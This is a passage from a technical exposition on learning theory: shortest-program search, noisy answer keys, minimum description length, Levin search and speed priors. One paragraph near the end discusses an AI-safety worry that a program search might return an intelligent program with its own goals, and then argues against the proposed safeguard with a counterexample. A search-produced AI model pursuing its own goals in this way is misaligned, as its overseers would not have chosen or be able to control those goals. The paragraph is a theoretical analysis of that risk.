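The counting bound depends on the tester drawing questions independently and at random, and on new questions coming from the same source. If someone produces 694,000 questions by rewording 10,000, the test is hardly better than one with 10,000. If the leap-year test only uses years between 1901 and 2099, the rule "divisible by 4" is always right, and adding more questions from that range won't eliminate it. The guarantee still holds for new questions about years in that range, but not for 2100.

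Aaronson gives a similar example with the question of whether 432,150 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). It belongs to the general problem of telling whether a large number is composite, which people find very hard, but also to the trivial problem of doing so for large numbers that end in 0. The program that a test selects depends on whether the test's other questions cover large numbers in general or only those that end in 0.

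Aaronson considers the assumption of a common source the theory's most serious drawback. The assumption fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a scientist who predicts something unlike anything observed so far.

Under some conditions, the shortest passing program is also right on new kinds of questions. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study when the simplest program that passes a test on every string of zeros and ones up to a certain length is also right on all longer strings. The answer is simple for finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. A two-state automaton can tell whether a string contains an even number of ones.

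If the correct automaton has $c$ states, testing every string of length up to $2c - 2$ guarantees that the simplest automaton that passes is correct on strings of any length. The simplest one has at most $c$ states, because the correct one also passes. If two automata with at most $c$ states disagree on any string, they disagree on one of length $2c - 2$ or less. So an automaton of that size that agrees with the correct one on all the tested strings agrees with it on every string. The test has 7 strings for two states, counting the empty one, and 524,287 for ten states.

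Chen and colleagues found a similar limit for programs that compare the number of ones in a string with a threshold. The programs are written in a language modelled on transformers, the type of network used for large language models. If a program's constants are whole numbers no larger than $T$, testing strings up to a length of order $T^2$ is enough.

For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as brackets, testing all strings up to some length is always enough, but no program can calculate an upper limit for that length from the size of the grammar. If one could, a program could also decide whether any two grammars describe the same language by comparing them on all strings up to the limit, which has been proved impossible. The same problem affects searches through ordinary programs, because a general-purpose programming language can express every context-free grammar.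 The shortest program that fits all short inputs will be right on all inputs once the test is long enough, but there is no general way to calculate when that is.

In the worst case, no other method can work with shorter inputs. If two programs within a given size limit agree on the whole test but differ elsewhere, any method that picks one will be wrong when the other is correct.

### How long a general program has to be

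The remaining assumption is that a short general program exists. For some questions, none does. If a test asks for people's telephone numbers, a program that answers every such question must contain something close to the whole directory, and the search will return a program that stores only the numbers on the test. If a general program has a million bits instead of 10,000, the break-even size in the running example rises to 999,000 questions, and the counting bound requires about 69 million.

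Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are usually highly structured, so short programs can fit them. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that this may explain why learning works, but point out that it is a substantial assumption about the data and doesn't follow from any theorem. They suggest that some of the structure may come from the people who select and organize what goes into a data set.

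Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a lower limit on the length of programs that can learn to predict many different sequences. A predictor here is a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next symbol. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Legg showed that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $k$ bits must itself have a complexity of at least about $k$ bits.

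The proof constructs a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's prediction from the symbols before it. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing each prediction, so the sequence is only a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor. A predictor much simpler than $k$ bits therefore fails on some sequence simpler than $k$ bits.

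Legg also showed that $k$ bits, plus a term of order $\log k$, are enough for a predictor of all sequences of complexity up to $k$. So a test meant to select a predictor for all sequences up to a million bits of complexity has to be long enough that the shortest program to pass it has about a million bits. Mathematicians could not replace the test with a proof that a candidate has this ability. Legg proved that any consistent formal system that can express the claim has a level of complexity beyond which no such proof exists for any predictor. He estimates that level at around 1,000 bits.

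Only sequences that take extremely long to compute force predictors to be long. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the $k$th symbol in fewer than $2^k$ steps. After seeing $k$ symbols, it runs every program of up to $k$ bits for $2^{k+1}$ steps each, discards those whose output doesn't match what it has seen, and uses the first remaining program to predict the next symbol. The predictor's length is fixed, so more complex sequences of this kind don't require a longer test. After 50 symbols, a single prediction takes about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps, but this doesn't affect the predictor's rank if the search ranks programs only by length.

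## What wrong answers in the test do to the shortest program

If the answer key contains a mistake, the general program fails the test, so a search that requires a perfect score returns a different program. On a long test, that program combines a general rule with code that reproduces the key's mistakes.

Suppose the general program is 10,000 bits long, the test has 100,000 yes/no questions with as many yeses as noes, and a random tenth of the answers in the key are wrong. Recording which answers are wrong takes $H(0.1) = 0.469$ bits per question, or 46,900 bits. With 1,000 bits of lookup code, the general program and its exceptions come to 57,900 bits. A program that memorizes the whole key takes 101,000 bits, so the general program with its exceptions is shorter.

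Each extra question adds 0.469 bits to the mixture and 1 bit to the memorizing program, so the mixture becomes the shorter of the two only when the test has more than about 18,800 questions. With a correct key, the general program becomes shorter than the memorizing program above 9,000 questions.

### Two ways to store the exceptions

The safest way to store the exceptions is to list those questions in full and reverse the general rule's answer to any question on the list. A new question almost never matches an entry, so the program almost always answers it with the general rule.

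In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) tested a similar method on an artificial task. Each question consisted of a number from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant bits, and the correct answer depended only on whether the number was at least 4. About 15% of the answers were wrong. The method stored all 4,096 training questions with their answers. For a new question, it gave the majority answer among the training questions with the same number. New questions were marked against equally noisy answers, so an error of about 15% was unavoidable. The method's error was 0.1 percentage points above that level, compared with 12.5 points for a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the most similar training question.

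Both methods matched nearly every training answer. Nikolaou proved that all methods with a perfect score store the same amount of information about the noise, about 2,437 bits in this task. The methods differ in how much of the noise affects their answers to new questions.

However, a full list of exceptions is long. If each question has 1,000 bits, listing 10,000 exceptions takes 10 million bits. The seeded hash function of Manoj and Srebro can, with a seed of about 46,900 bits, return "reverse" for the 10,000 exceptions and "keep" for the other 90,000 questions on the test. But it also returns "reverse" for about a tenth of all questions outside the test, and those answers become wrong because the general rule was right.

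A hash function that reverses fewer answers needs a longer seed. Let $L$ be the share of wrong answers in the key, and suppose a random function returns "reverse" with probability $q$ for each question. It is right about all $n$ questions on the test with probability $q^{Ln}(1-q)^{(1-L)n}$, so finding one that works takes a seed of about

$$n\left(L\log_2\frac{1}{q} + (1-L)\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}\right)$$

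bits. This is smallest when $q = L$. For the test of 100,000 questions with a tenth of the answers wrong, the lengths are:

| New answers reversed | Seed length in bits |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52,200 |
| 10% | 46,900 |
| 5% | 49,900 |
| 1% | 67,700 |
| 0.1% | 99,800 |

Halving the damage would cost only 3,000 bits, but a search for the shortest program won't spend them.

Programs that don't use a hash function face the same trade-off. Manoj and Srebro proved that, if the mistakes are random, the formula is also a lower limit on the average length of any passing program that disagrees with the true rule on a share $q$ of new questions. On the test, a passing program disagrees with the true rule on a share $L$ of the questions. If it disagreed much less often elsewhere, its disagreements would help identify which questions were on the test, so the program would have to contain information about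 those questions. But recording the mistakes alone takes $nH(L)$ bits, and a program barely longer than that has no room for this extra information.

### How many new answers are wrong

With random mistakes, the shortest passing program is therefore wrong about as often as the key. Researchers usually measure its error against new answers that contain the same share of mistakes. The program disagrees with a new answer whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens with probability $2L(1-L)$, or 18% for $L = 10\%$. Harel and colleagues give the conversion between the two measures, by which an 18% error against the noisy answers is a 10% error against the true ones. The general program would have an error of 10% against the noisy answers and 0% against the true ones.

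Manoj and Srebro proved that the expected error tends to $2L(1-L)$ as the test gets longer, so adding more questions with the same share of mistakes doesn't help. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same limit. This is called tempered overfitting, meaning that the error is higher than the best achievable but lower than that of guessing.

Mistakes in a real key may not be random, since its writer probably got hard questions wrong more often. For mistakes that depend on the question in any way, Manoj and Srebro give an upper bound of $1 - 2^{-H(L)}$, which is about 28% for $L = 10\%$. The argument resembles the counting argument for correct keys. A program that disagrees with a share $e$ of the noisy answers matches all $n$ of them with probability $(1-e)^n$, so such a program is likely to pass by luck only once the search has reached programs of about $n\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$ bits. The search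 stops at about $nH(L)$ bits, because the mixture passes at that length. Therefore $\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$ is at most $H(L)$, which gives the bound.

| Wrong answers in the key | Limit for random mistakes | Upper bound for any mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 20% | 32% | 39% |
| 40% | 48% | 49% |

Mistakes that are not spread randomly across the questions can also do less harm. Suppose the key is always right on four fifths of the questions, and its answers to the other fifth, which contains easily recognizable questions, are coin tosses. A tenth of its answers are then wrong. The shortest program can limit its reversals to the recognizable fifth, where no program can predict the key better than chance, so its error against the noisy answers is 10%, the lowest achievable.

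Nobody knows whether any pattern of mistakes raises the error of the shortest program above $2L(1-L)$. Manoj and Srebro think one might if the best rule is simple but no program can compute how likely the key is to be wrong on a given question.

### The smallest networks that fit the key

This analysis doesn't cover searches that limit running time, because Manoj and Srebro's program takes astronomically long to run. Harel and colleagues proved similar results for neural networks whose weights and outputs are all 0 or 1. They run the network for the true rule alongside a network that memorizes the mistakes. For a long test, the memorizing network needs little more than $nH(L)$ weights. Two more layers reverse the true-rule network's answer whenever the memorizing network outputs 1.

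The same two limits therefore hold for the smallest network of a given depth that fits the whole key. With 10% of the answers wrong, its error is 18% if the mistakes are random and at most about 28% otherwise. The limits also hold for a network picked at random from all those of a given size that fit the key, even if that size is far larger than necessary.

The proof requires at least 16 layers and far more questions than the square of the question length. It also becomes much weaker if the weights can take more values. When 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, the general bound rises from 28% to about 48% if each weight can take four values, and to 73% if it can take sixteen, which is worse than guessing.

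Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study randomly chosen networks with continuous weights and numerical answers, where an adversary may choose which answers to corrupt. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their upper bound on a deep network's error tends to the share of corrupted answers times the network's width. For a network 100 units wide, the bound is therefore informative only if fewer than about 1% of the answers are corrupted, though the true error may be much lower. Their proof uses a small network that fits each corrupted answer with a narrow spike that changes few other answers, but they don't expect a randomly chosen network to contain such spikes.

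### Letting the program miss some answers

A search can also accept an imperfect score if the program is short enough. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse a search that returns the program with the smallest value of

$$\lambda\,l + \log_2\binom{n}{k}.$$

Here $l$ is the program's length in bits and $k$ is the number of answers in the key that it misses, at most half of them. The second term, about $nH(k/n)$, is the number of bits needed to specify which answers it misses. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much length counts in the search. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum is the combined length of the program and a list of corrections, so minimizing it is a version of the minimum description length principle. The search returns the program without the corrections, so they can't affect new questions.

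For the test of 100,000 questions with a random tenth of the answers wrong, three programs have these totals:

| $\lambda$ | Same answer every time (20 bits) | General program (10,000 bits) | Mixture with a perfect score (57,900 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 51,900 | **29,000** |
| 1 | 100,000 | **56,900** | 57,900 |
| 3 | 100,100 | **76,900** | 173,700 |
| 10 | **100,200** | 146,900 | 579,000 |

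The general program wins at $\lambda = 1$, but only by 1,000 bits, the length of the lookup code. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the search still memorizes the mistakes, and at $\lambda = 10$ the length penalty is so heavy that the search returns a program that ignores the question.

The narrow win at $\lambda = 1$ doesn't carry over to every task. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004), Grünwald and Langford constructed tasks where this search never settles on the best program, however long the test is. If the best program has an error of $L$, the search can choose one with an error close to $H(L)/2$. The gap is largest at $L = 20\%$, where the chosen program's error can approach 36%. They proved that Bayesian inference, which combines the predictions of many programs, can fail in the same way.

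Zhu and Srebro found the exact worst case for every fixed $\lambda$, using a simpler task. Each question is an endless string of bits, and program number $i$ returns the $i$th bit as its answer. Program 0 has an error of 10%. All the others have an error of 27%, and their mistakes are independent of one another. Each of these worse programs has a $0.73^n$ chance of passing all $n$ questions, so one of the first $1/0.73^n$ or so will pass by luck. Specifying program $i$ takes about $\log_2 i$ bits, which is about $0.454n$ bits for that program. Program 0 needs $0.469n$ bits of corrections, so the search at $\lambda = 1$ returns the worse program.

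The same calculation works for any error below $1 - 2^{-H(L)/\lambda}$ when $\lambda$ is at most 1, and a more complicated formula applies when $\lambda$ is above 1. If the best program has an error of 10%, the worst case is 28% at $\lambda = 1$, 17% at $\lambda = 2$ and 11% at $\lambda = 10$. The worst case is worse than guessing when $\lambda$ is below 0.469, and it tends to 100% as $\lambda$ tends to 0.

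These figures are for the least favourable task and description language. The search selects the bad programs in the example because each may read only one bit. In an ordinary programming language, a short program could take the majority of the first thousand bits and would almost always be right. Ordinary program length also avoids the catastrophe as $\lambda$ tends to 0, where the search requires a perfect score and Manoj and Srebro's bound of 28% applies.

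To reach the error of the best program, $\lambda$ has to increase with the length of the test. Zhu and Srebro bound the excess error by a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\,(l^* + \log_2 n)}{n},$$

plus a term that vanishes as the test grows, where $l^*$ is the length of the best program. The first part falls as $\lambda$ rises and limits memorizing. The second part rises with $\lambda$ and limits the opposite failure, where the search returns a program that is too simple. Both parts vanish as long as $\lambda$ grows without limit but more slowly than $n/\log n$. The best choice is $\lambda = \sqrt{n/(l^* + \log_2 n)}$, which grows roughly like the square root of the number of questions.

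If $\lambda$ grows as fast as the test, the search may never learn anything. For example, if the good program is 3.2 bits longer than a bad one and $\lambda$ is $10n$, the extra length adds a penalty of $32n$, while a better score removes at most $n$ bits of corrections. The search returns the bad program however long the test is, and its error can be close to 50%.

On a finite test, the exact value of $\lambda$ matters. For the 10,000-bit general program and 100,000 questions, the formula gives a $\lambda$ of about 3.2, and the search selects the general program. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{n}$ instead gives 316, and the search returns the program that always gives the same answer. Under this rule, the general program would overtake it only at about 355 million questions. To choose $\lambda$, the tester therefore needs to know roughly how long the general program is.

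If the mistakes are random, $\lambda = 1$ also leads to the best program eventually. But no test length is sufficient for all tasks of this kind, even if the best program is short.

Some practical searches make this trade-off. Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes minimizing description length as a popular way to handle noisy examples. Its proposed method minimizes the length of a message that communicates the examples using the rules.

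### What a perfect score costs

In the example with 100,000 questions, a search with $\lambda = 3$ returns the general program, which has 10,000 bits and gets every new question right. A search that requires a perfect score returns a program that is almost six times as long and gets a tenth of new questions wrong. Doubling the test to 200,000 questions would add 46,900 bits to this longer program without making it more accurate.

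The longer program still contains the general rule, and a tester can recover the rule's answers if the mistakes are random. Suppose the tester runs the search on 11 separate tests, and each resulting program reverses a different random tenth of new answers. A majority vote is wrong only if at least six programs reverse the same answer, which happens on about 0.03% of questions. Nikolaou proved that such voting removes random variation exponentially fast as the number of voters grows, but keeps any error that most voters share.

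Neither voting nor a higher $\lambda$ helps if the mistakes follow a simple rule. If the person who writes the answer key believes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, the rule "divisible by 4" gets a perfect score and is shorter than the correct one. Any search that favours short programs will prefer it, and it will also get a perfect score on each new test the same person writes.

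## Levin search: charging for the logarithm of running time

A search that ranks programs by length alone gets stuck on programs that never halt. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search that avoids this problem. It gives every program a limited number of steps, with lower limits for longer programs, and raises the limits until some program succeeds.

### How the search divides its time

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version of Levin search for an ordinary computer. The search works in phases, with a time limit $T$ that starts at 2 steps. In each phase it goes through all programs of up to $\log_2 T$ bits, shortest first. It runs each program $p$ for at most $T \cdot 2^{-l(p)}$ steps, where $l(p)$ is the program's length in bits, and checks the output. If the output is correct, the search returns the program. If no program succeeds,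 it doubles $T$ and starts again from the shortest program. In the tenth phase, for example, $T$ is 1,024, so a 3-bit program can run for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for one.

A phase with limit $T$ takes at most $T$ steps, because the sum of $2^{-l(p)}$ is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. All phases up to that one therefore take at most $2 + 4 + \dots + T = 2T - 2$ steps, so starting over in every phase only doubles the work.

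Suppose a program of $l$ bits solves the problem in $t$ steps, including the time for checking its output. It succeeds in the first phase where $T \cdot 2^{-l} \ge t$, which means $T \ge 2^l t$. Since $T$ doubles from phase to phase, it is then still below $2 \cdot 2^l t$, and the whole search takes fewer than

$$2^{\,l+2}\,t$$

steps. Chedid's own bound is half as large because it assumes that the last limit fits the program exactly.

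Taking logarithms of $T \ge 2^l t$ gives $\log_2 T \ge l + \log_2 t$. The right-hand side is the program's Levin cost, in which doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to the length. Phase $k$ has the limit $T = 2^k$, so a program has enough time in that phase exactly when its Levin cost is at most $k$. The search therefore returns a program whose Levin cost is within one bit of the lowest possible.

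*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) compares Levin search with a cruder schedule named SIMPLE. SIMPLE runs the first program on every second step, the second program on every second step that remains, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program $k$ then takes about $2^k$ times its own running time, a factor that grows quickly down the list. Because Levin search is itself one of the programs on the list, SIMPLE can be slower than Levin search by at most a large constant factor.

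Levin designed the search for problems where a program can quickly check a proposed solution, such as finding the factors of a number. The search needs this check because an arbitrary program can print anything. With a fixed test, checking means running a candidate program on all the questions and comparing its answers with the key. Schmidhuber points out in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that counting the time spent checking automatically penalizes results that are hard to test.

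The factor $2^l$ makes the search impractical for all but very short programs. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite."

Hutter avoided the factor for problems that have a formal specification. His algorithm searches through proofs and runs only programs proven to meet the specification within a known time bound. Its running time is at most five times that bound, plus the time for finding the proof and computing the bound, which can be enormous. It would never run a memorizing program, since such a program doesn't meet the specification. But a test is only a list of examples and doesn't specify the right answers to other questions.

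### When a table beats the general program

Suppose a memorizing program has a length of $l_M$ bits and takes $t_M$ steps to complete the test, while the general program has $l_G$ bits and takes $t_G$ steps. The memorizing program has the lower Levin cost if

$$\log_2\frac{t_G}{t_M} > l_M - l_G.$$

Levin search favors memorized answers over the general program only if the logarithm of the speed ratio exceeds the number of bits that the general program saves. A longer test multiplies both running times by the same factor, so the number of questions does not affect the ratio.

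In the running example, the general program takes 50 steps per question and the memorizing program takes 5. This tenfold speed advantage offsets $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of length. Each question adds one bit to the memorizing program, so the break-even size rises from 9,000 questions to about 9,003. On a test of 20,000 questions, the memorizing program is 11,000 bits longer and would have to run $2^{11{,}000}$ times as fast as the general program to break even.

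The shift is larger if each answer takes less space. If only a hundredth of the answers are yes, an answer takes 0.081 bits, so 3.3 bits can store the answers to 41 more questions. But the break-even size is then about 111,000 questions, so the shift is still tiny.

Checking time makes the advantage even smaller. If comparing an answer with the key takes 10 steps, the two programs take 60 and 15 steps per question. The speed ratio falls from 10 to 4, so the advantage is only 2 bits.

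The advantage a program can gain from speed is also limited in practice. Schmidhuber remarks that factors beyond $2^{500}$ don't make sense within this universe. If so, the logarithms of the running times of any two programs that can finish on a real computer differ by at most 500 bits. In the running example, a 500-bit difference would raise the break-even size only from 9,000 to 9,500.

Levin cost eliminates some memorizing programs that are short but extremely slow. For example, the search through grids in Manoj and Srebro's seeded hash function can add 550 billion bits to its cost on a test of ten 20-bit questions. But this doesn't help the general program much, because a retrieval structure is nearly as short and returns each answer in a few steps.

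### Three examples with a hundred inputs

Jürgen Schmidhuber tested a form of Levin search in the 1990s, first in *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1995). One task was to count the ones in a string of 100 bits. The search looked for programs that write the 100 weights of a neural network that multiplies each input bit by its weight and adds the results. The count is right for every input only if all the weights are 1.

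The training set had only three examples. Infinitely many choices of the 100 weights fit all three, but almost all of them give wrong counts on new inputs. Schmidhuber's search found the weights that are right for every input. In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), he reported that the method could generalize better than any earlier neural network algorithm, at least on toy problems small enough for the search.

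Piepenbrock and Brugman, in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated the experiment with the original 13 instructions. Their search found two solutions, each four numbers long. One is 1, 0, 2, 0. The first two numbers mean "output the contents of cell 0", and the last two mean "jump to cell 0". Cell 0 holds the program's own first number, which is 1, so the program outputs 1 repeatedly until it has filled in all the weights, which takes 201 steps. The other solution is 1, 1, 2, 0, which outputs the 1 in cell 1 instead. Both are right on all inputs, and the search needed only 74 runs to cover programs up to this length.

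A 2026 reproduction, cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, shows how length and running time interact during a search. Its language has eight instructions of 3 bits each, and its programs read the input directly. The search found this program:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| PUSH0 | start the count at 0 |
| HERE | mark the start of the loop |
| BIT | read the next input bit |
| ADD | add it to the count |
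| LOOP | go back if any input remains |

The program has 15 bits and takes 402 steps on a 100-bit input, so its Levin cost is $15 + \log_2 402 = 23.7$. In round 23, programs of this length could run for $2^{23-15} = 256$ steps, which was too few. In round 24 the limit was 512, and the program passed. By then the search had tried 770,603 programs, many of them more than once, since there are only 299,592 different programs of up to six instructions. It had executed about 5.8 million steps in roughly a second. The program got all 200 new inputs right because it counts the ones.

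The reproduction differs from the original in several ways:

- It looks for a program that counts, while Schmidhuber looked for a program that writes weights.
- Its language is smaller and has a built-in loop that runs until the input ends.
- It tries programs in a fixed order, while the original drew them at random with probabilities that could change as the search found solutions.
- It chose training inputs with exactly 25, 50 and 75 ones.
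- It only tries programs of up to 18 bits, or six instructions. The original had no such cap.

The cap excluded any long table, and the language cannot express an ordinary lookup table of any length because no instruction chooses the program's next step based on the value of an input bit. Every program therefore returns a constant plus a weighted sum of the input bits. A program could still memorize the three examples with weights that fit only those inputs, but six instructions leave little room for this.

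Three examples were therefore enough for perfect generalization largely because the language made counting very easy to express and memorizing very hard. The counting bound for correct answer keys gives no guarantee here, since for a 15-bit program and three random questions it allows an error above 100%.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Schmidhuber later extended Levin search to a series of tasks in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. The search stores each solution it finds, and later programs can call a stored solution or edit a copy of it. A long program can then have a short description if most of it is already in storage.

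He first trained the system on a simple language whose strings consist of some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. In about 0.3 days on a personal computer, it found a program that worked for every length up to 30. He then trained it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few more days, the system found a program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30. The solution to the first task had made this search about 1,000 times faster, a saving of 10 bits.

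Levin search could not have found a memorized solution to the largest puzzles. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves, so a program that listed them would need more than a billion bits, even at one bit per move. The general program also has to make a billion moves, but Levin search penalizes only the logarithm of running time, and the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30.

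### Short programs that try every possibility

A general program can work by brute force, going through all possible answers and checking each one. Such a program is often very short, and Levin cost counts only the logarithm of its running time, so it can have a lower cost than both a table and an efficient general program.

For instance, a Python program can test whether $x$ is prime by dividing it by every smaller number from 2 up:

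```
all(x%d for d in range(2,x))
```

This program is 28 characters long and correct for every whole number from 2 up. On a 100-digit prime it takes about $10^{100}$ steps, more than any computer could perform, but this adds only 332 bits to its Levin cost, the equivalent of about 40 characters of code at 8 bits each. So a fast program that is always right has a lower Levin cost only if it is less than about 40 characters longer, and its own running time lowers that limit.

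A fast shortcut rule can do better than either:

```
pow(2,x-1,x)==1
```

This program has 15 characters and checks whether $2^{x-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $x$. This is true for every odd prime, by Fermat's little theorem. It is also true for 245 numbers below a million that aren't prime, starting with 341, and the program wrongly rejects 2. On a test of 1,000 random numbers up to a million, the program has about a 78% chance of passing. Levin search would return it before the exhaustive program whenever it passes, because it is shorter and faster.

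### Searching for an answer or storing it

For a single question, exhaustive search incurs about the same penalty as storing the answer. If the answer has $n$ bits, storing it adds $n$ bits to the program's length, while trying all $2^n$ candidates adds $n$ bits to the logarithm of the running time. The search also needs code for checking candidates, so it has no advantage over the stored answer.

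Some people in AI safety have built on this to address their worry that a search for a program to solve a hard problem might return an intelligent program with its own goals, which would itself search for the solution. They argue that under Levin cost, the search should be at least as likely to return a program that just contains the answer. This assumes that a smarter search needs one more bit of built-in knowledge each time it halves its search time. If so, no search can bring the sum of length and log time below $n$ bits, and an intelligent program can at best tie with the one that contains the answer.

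Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, is a counterexample to the assumption. Suppose the task is to find 1,000 unknown bits from 1,000 equations, each giving whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. Storing the answer takes 1,000 bits, and exhaustive search adds at least 1,000 bits for its running time. Elimination takes about $1{,}000^3$ steps, which adds only about 30 bits. Its code is the same length for any number of unknowns, so for large systems its code length plus the logarithm of its running time is far smaller than the length of the stored answer.

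The assumption is more plausible for NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems and have no known fast general method. But if all of intelligence worked like that, every intelligent program would need an enormous amount of built-in knowledge, and no way of making one would be better than exhaustive search.

The tie between searching and storing also disappears when a test has more than one question. Suppose each answer has 40 bits, and a 2,000-bit program finds it by trying all $2^{40}$ candidates, at 1,000 steps per candidate. Leaving out the factor for the number of questions, which is the same for all programs, the program's Levin cost is $2{,}000 + 40 + 10 = 2{,}050$ bits. A table with 1,000 bits of lookup code and 5 steps per question has a Levin cost of about $40n + 1{,}002$ bits for $n$ questions, so the search has the lower cost from 27 questions on. This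 is because the table has to store 40 more bits for each question, while the search counts its 40 bits only once, since the same routine finds every answer.

This exhaustive program is general if its check is always correct, but at a billion steps per second it takes almost 13 days to answer one question. Suppose an efficient general program has 10,000 bits and takes 50 steps. Its Levin cost is about 10,006 bits, nearly 8,000 more than that of the exhaustive program, so Levin search would return the exhaustive one. Assuming the efficient program stayed equally fast, Levin search would return it only if the answers were longer than about 8,000 bits.

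On some tasks, exhaustive search is so slow that a table again ranks ahead of it. Suppose a test asks whether a given set of axioms, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, proves each of $N$ mathematical statements. No program can decide this for every possible statement. A table of the answers takes up to $N$ bits, but a much shorter program can pass by storing only the number of provable statements among the $N$. It goes through all possible proofs in order and ticks off each statement for which it finds one. When the number of ticks matches the stored number, it marks the remaining statements as unprovable.

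The stored number takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, or 20 bits for a million statements. The program still memorizes, since the number is specific to this list, but the number grows by only one bit when the list doubles in length. If the longest proof it must find has 100,000 bits, the program has to go through about $2^{100{,}000}$ candidates, so its Levin cost is a little over 100,000 bits. That is well below the million bits needed for a table of answers without a pattern.

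The result changes if the test contains all statements up to some length. As that length increases, the longest proof the program needs grows faster than any computable function. So does the logarithm of the running time, while $N$ grows only exponentially, so the table eventually has the lower total penalty. The same is true for other sums of a length penalty and a time penalty, unless the length penalty rises extremely fast or the time penalty extremely slowly.

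### Speed priors

Levin search returns a single program, while a speed prior uses the same idea to give each output a probability, by adding up the weights of all programs that produce it. Schmidhuber introduced the first speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and published it separately in 2002. He wanted a prior for possible histories of the universe, and postulated that all outputs whose fastest computation takes more than $t$ steps should have a combined probability inversely proportional to $t$.

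The definition uses the phases of Levin search without the checking. In phase $i$, each program $p$ of up to $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-l(p)}$ steps. The speed prior of a string $x$ is

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-l(p)},$$

where the inner sum is over the programs whose output begins with $x$ by the end of their time in phase $i$. (Strictly, it counts a program only if it has read all its bits by then.)

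One can also sample from this prior by tossing a coin. If the first heads comes on toss $i$, the machine is allowed $2^i$ steps. It starts running without a program, and a coin toss decides each program bit when the machine needs to read it. Each new bit halves the time that is left.

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that this definition charges for length twice. A program of $l$ bits that takes $t$ steps first succeeds in a phase numbered about $l + \log_2 t$, so the factor $2^{-i}$ is about $2^{-l}/t$. The inner sum multiplies this by another $2^{-l}$. Up to a constant factor, the prior is therefore

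$$S(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2l(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the time that $p$ takes to print $x$. They proposed a variant that charges for length once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-l(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Each program's weight here is 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost. In Schmidhuber's version, doubling the running time counts only as much as adding half a bit of length. If we compare just the two programs in the running example, the memorizing program's tenfold speed advantage then moves the break-even size by 1.7 questions instead of 3.3.

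Filan and colleagues also proved how well the variant predicts the next symbol of a sequence. Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose the sequence comes from a source whose probabilities a program can calculate in polynomial time, at least up to a constant factor. Let $L_n^*$ be the expected loss over $n$ symbols for a predictor that knows the source. A predictor that uses $S_{Kt}$ then has an expected loss of at most

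$$L_n^* + 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n^* D_n},$$

where $D_n$ grows no faster than $\log n$. The extra loss is at most of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$, so the extra loss per symbol tends to zero. If the source follows an efficiently computable rule but flips a random tenth of the symbols, the predictor's error approaches the unavoidable 10%. The shortest program with a perfect score on a long test, by comparison, has an error of 18% against equally noisy answers.

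If the sequence has no randomness, $L_n^*$ is zero and the bound becomes $2D_n$. $D_n$ is then at most $\ln 2$ times the Levin cost of any program that prints the first $n$ symbols. The predictor therefore makes at most about 1.39 errors for each bit of Levin cost.

Suppose a 10,000-bit program prints the correct answers to an endless series of yes/no questions, taking 50 steps for each. Its Levin cost for the first million answers is 10,026 bits, so the predictor makes at most about 13,900 errors on them. The bound for the first trillion answers is 28 errors higher. A predictor that stored past answers and guessed the new ones would make about 500,000 errors in the first million.

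Schmidhuber's prior also makes only logarithmically many errors on such sequences, though the double charge for length roughly doubles the bound, to about 27,800 in this example. The proof fails for random sources because the double charge squares the probability that the source gives to the sequence, which can make $D_n$ grow in proportion to $n$. Filan and colleagues suspected that no similar guarantee holds for Schmidhuber's prior, but left the question open.

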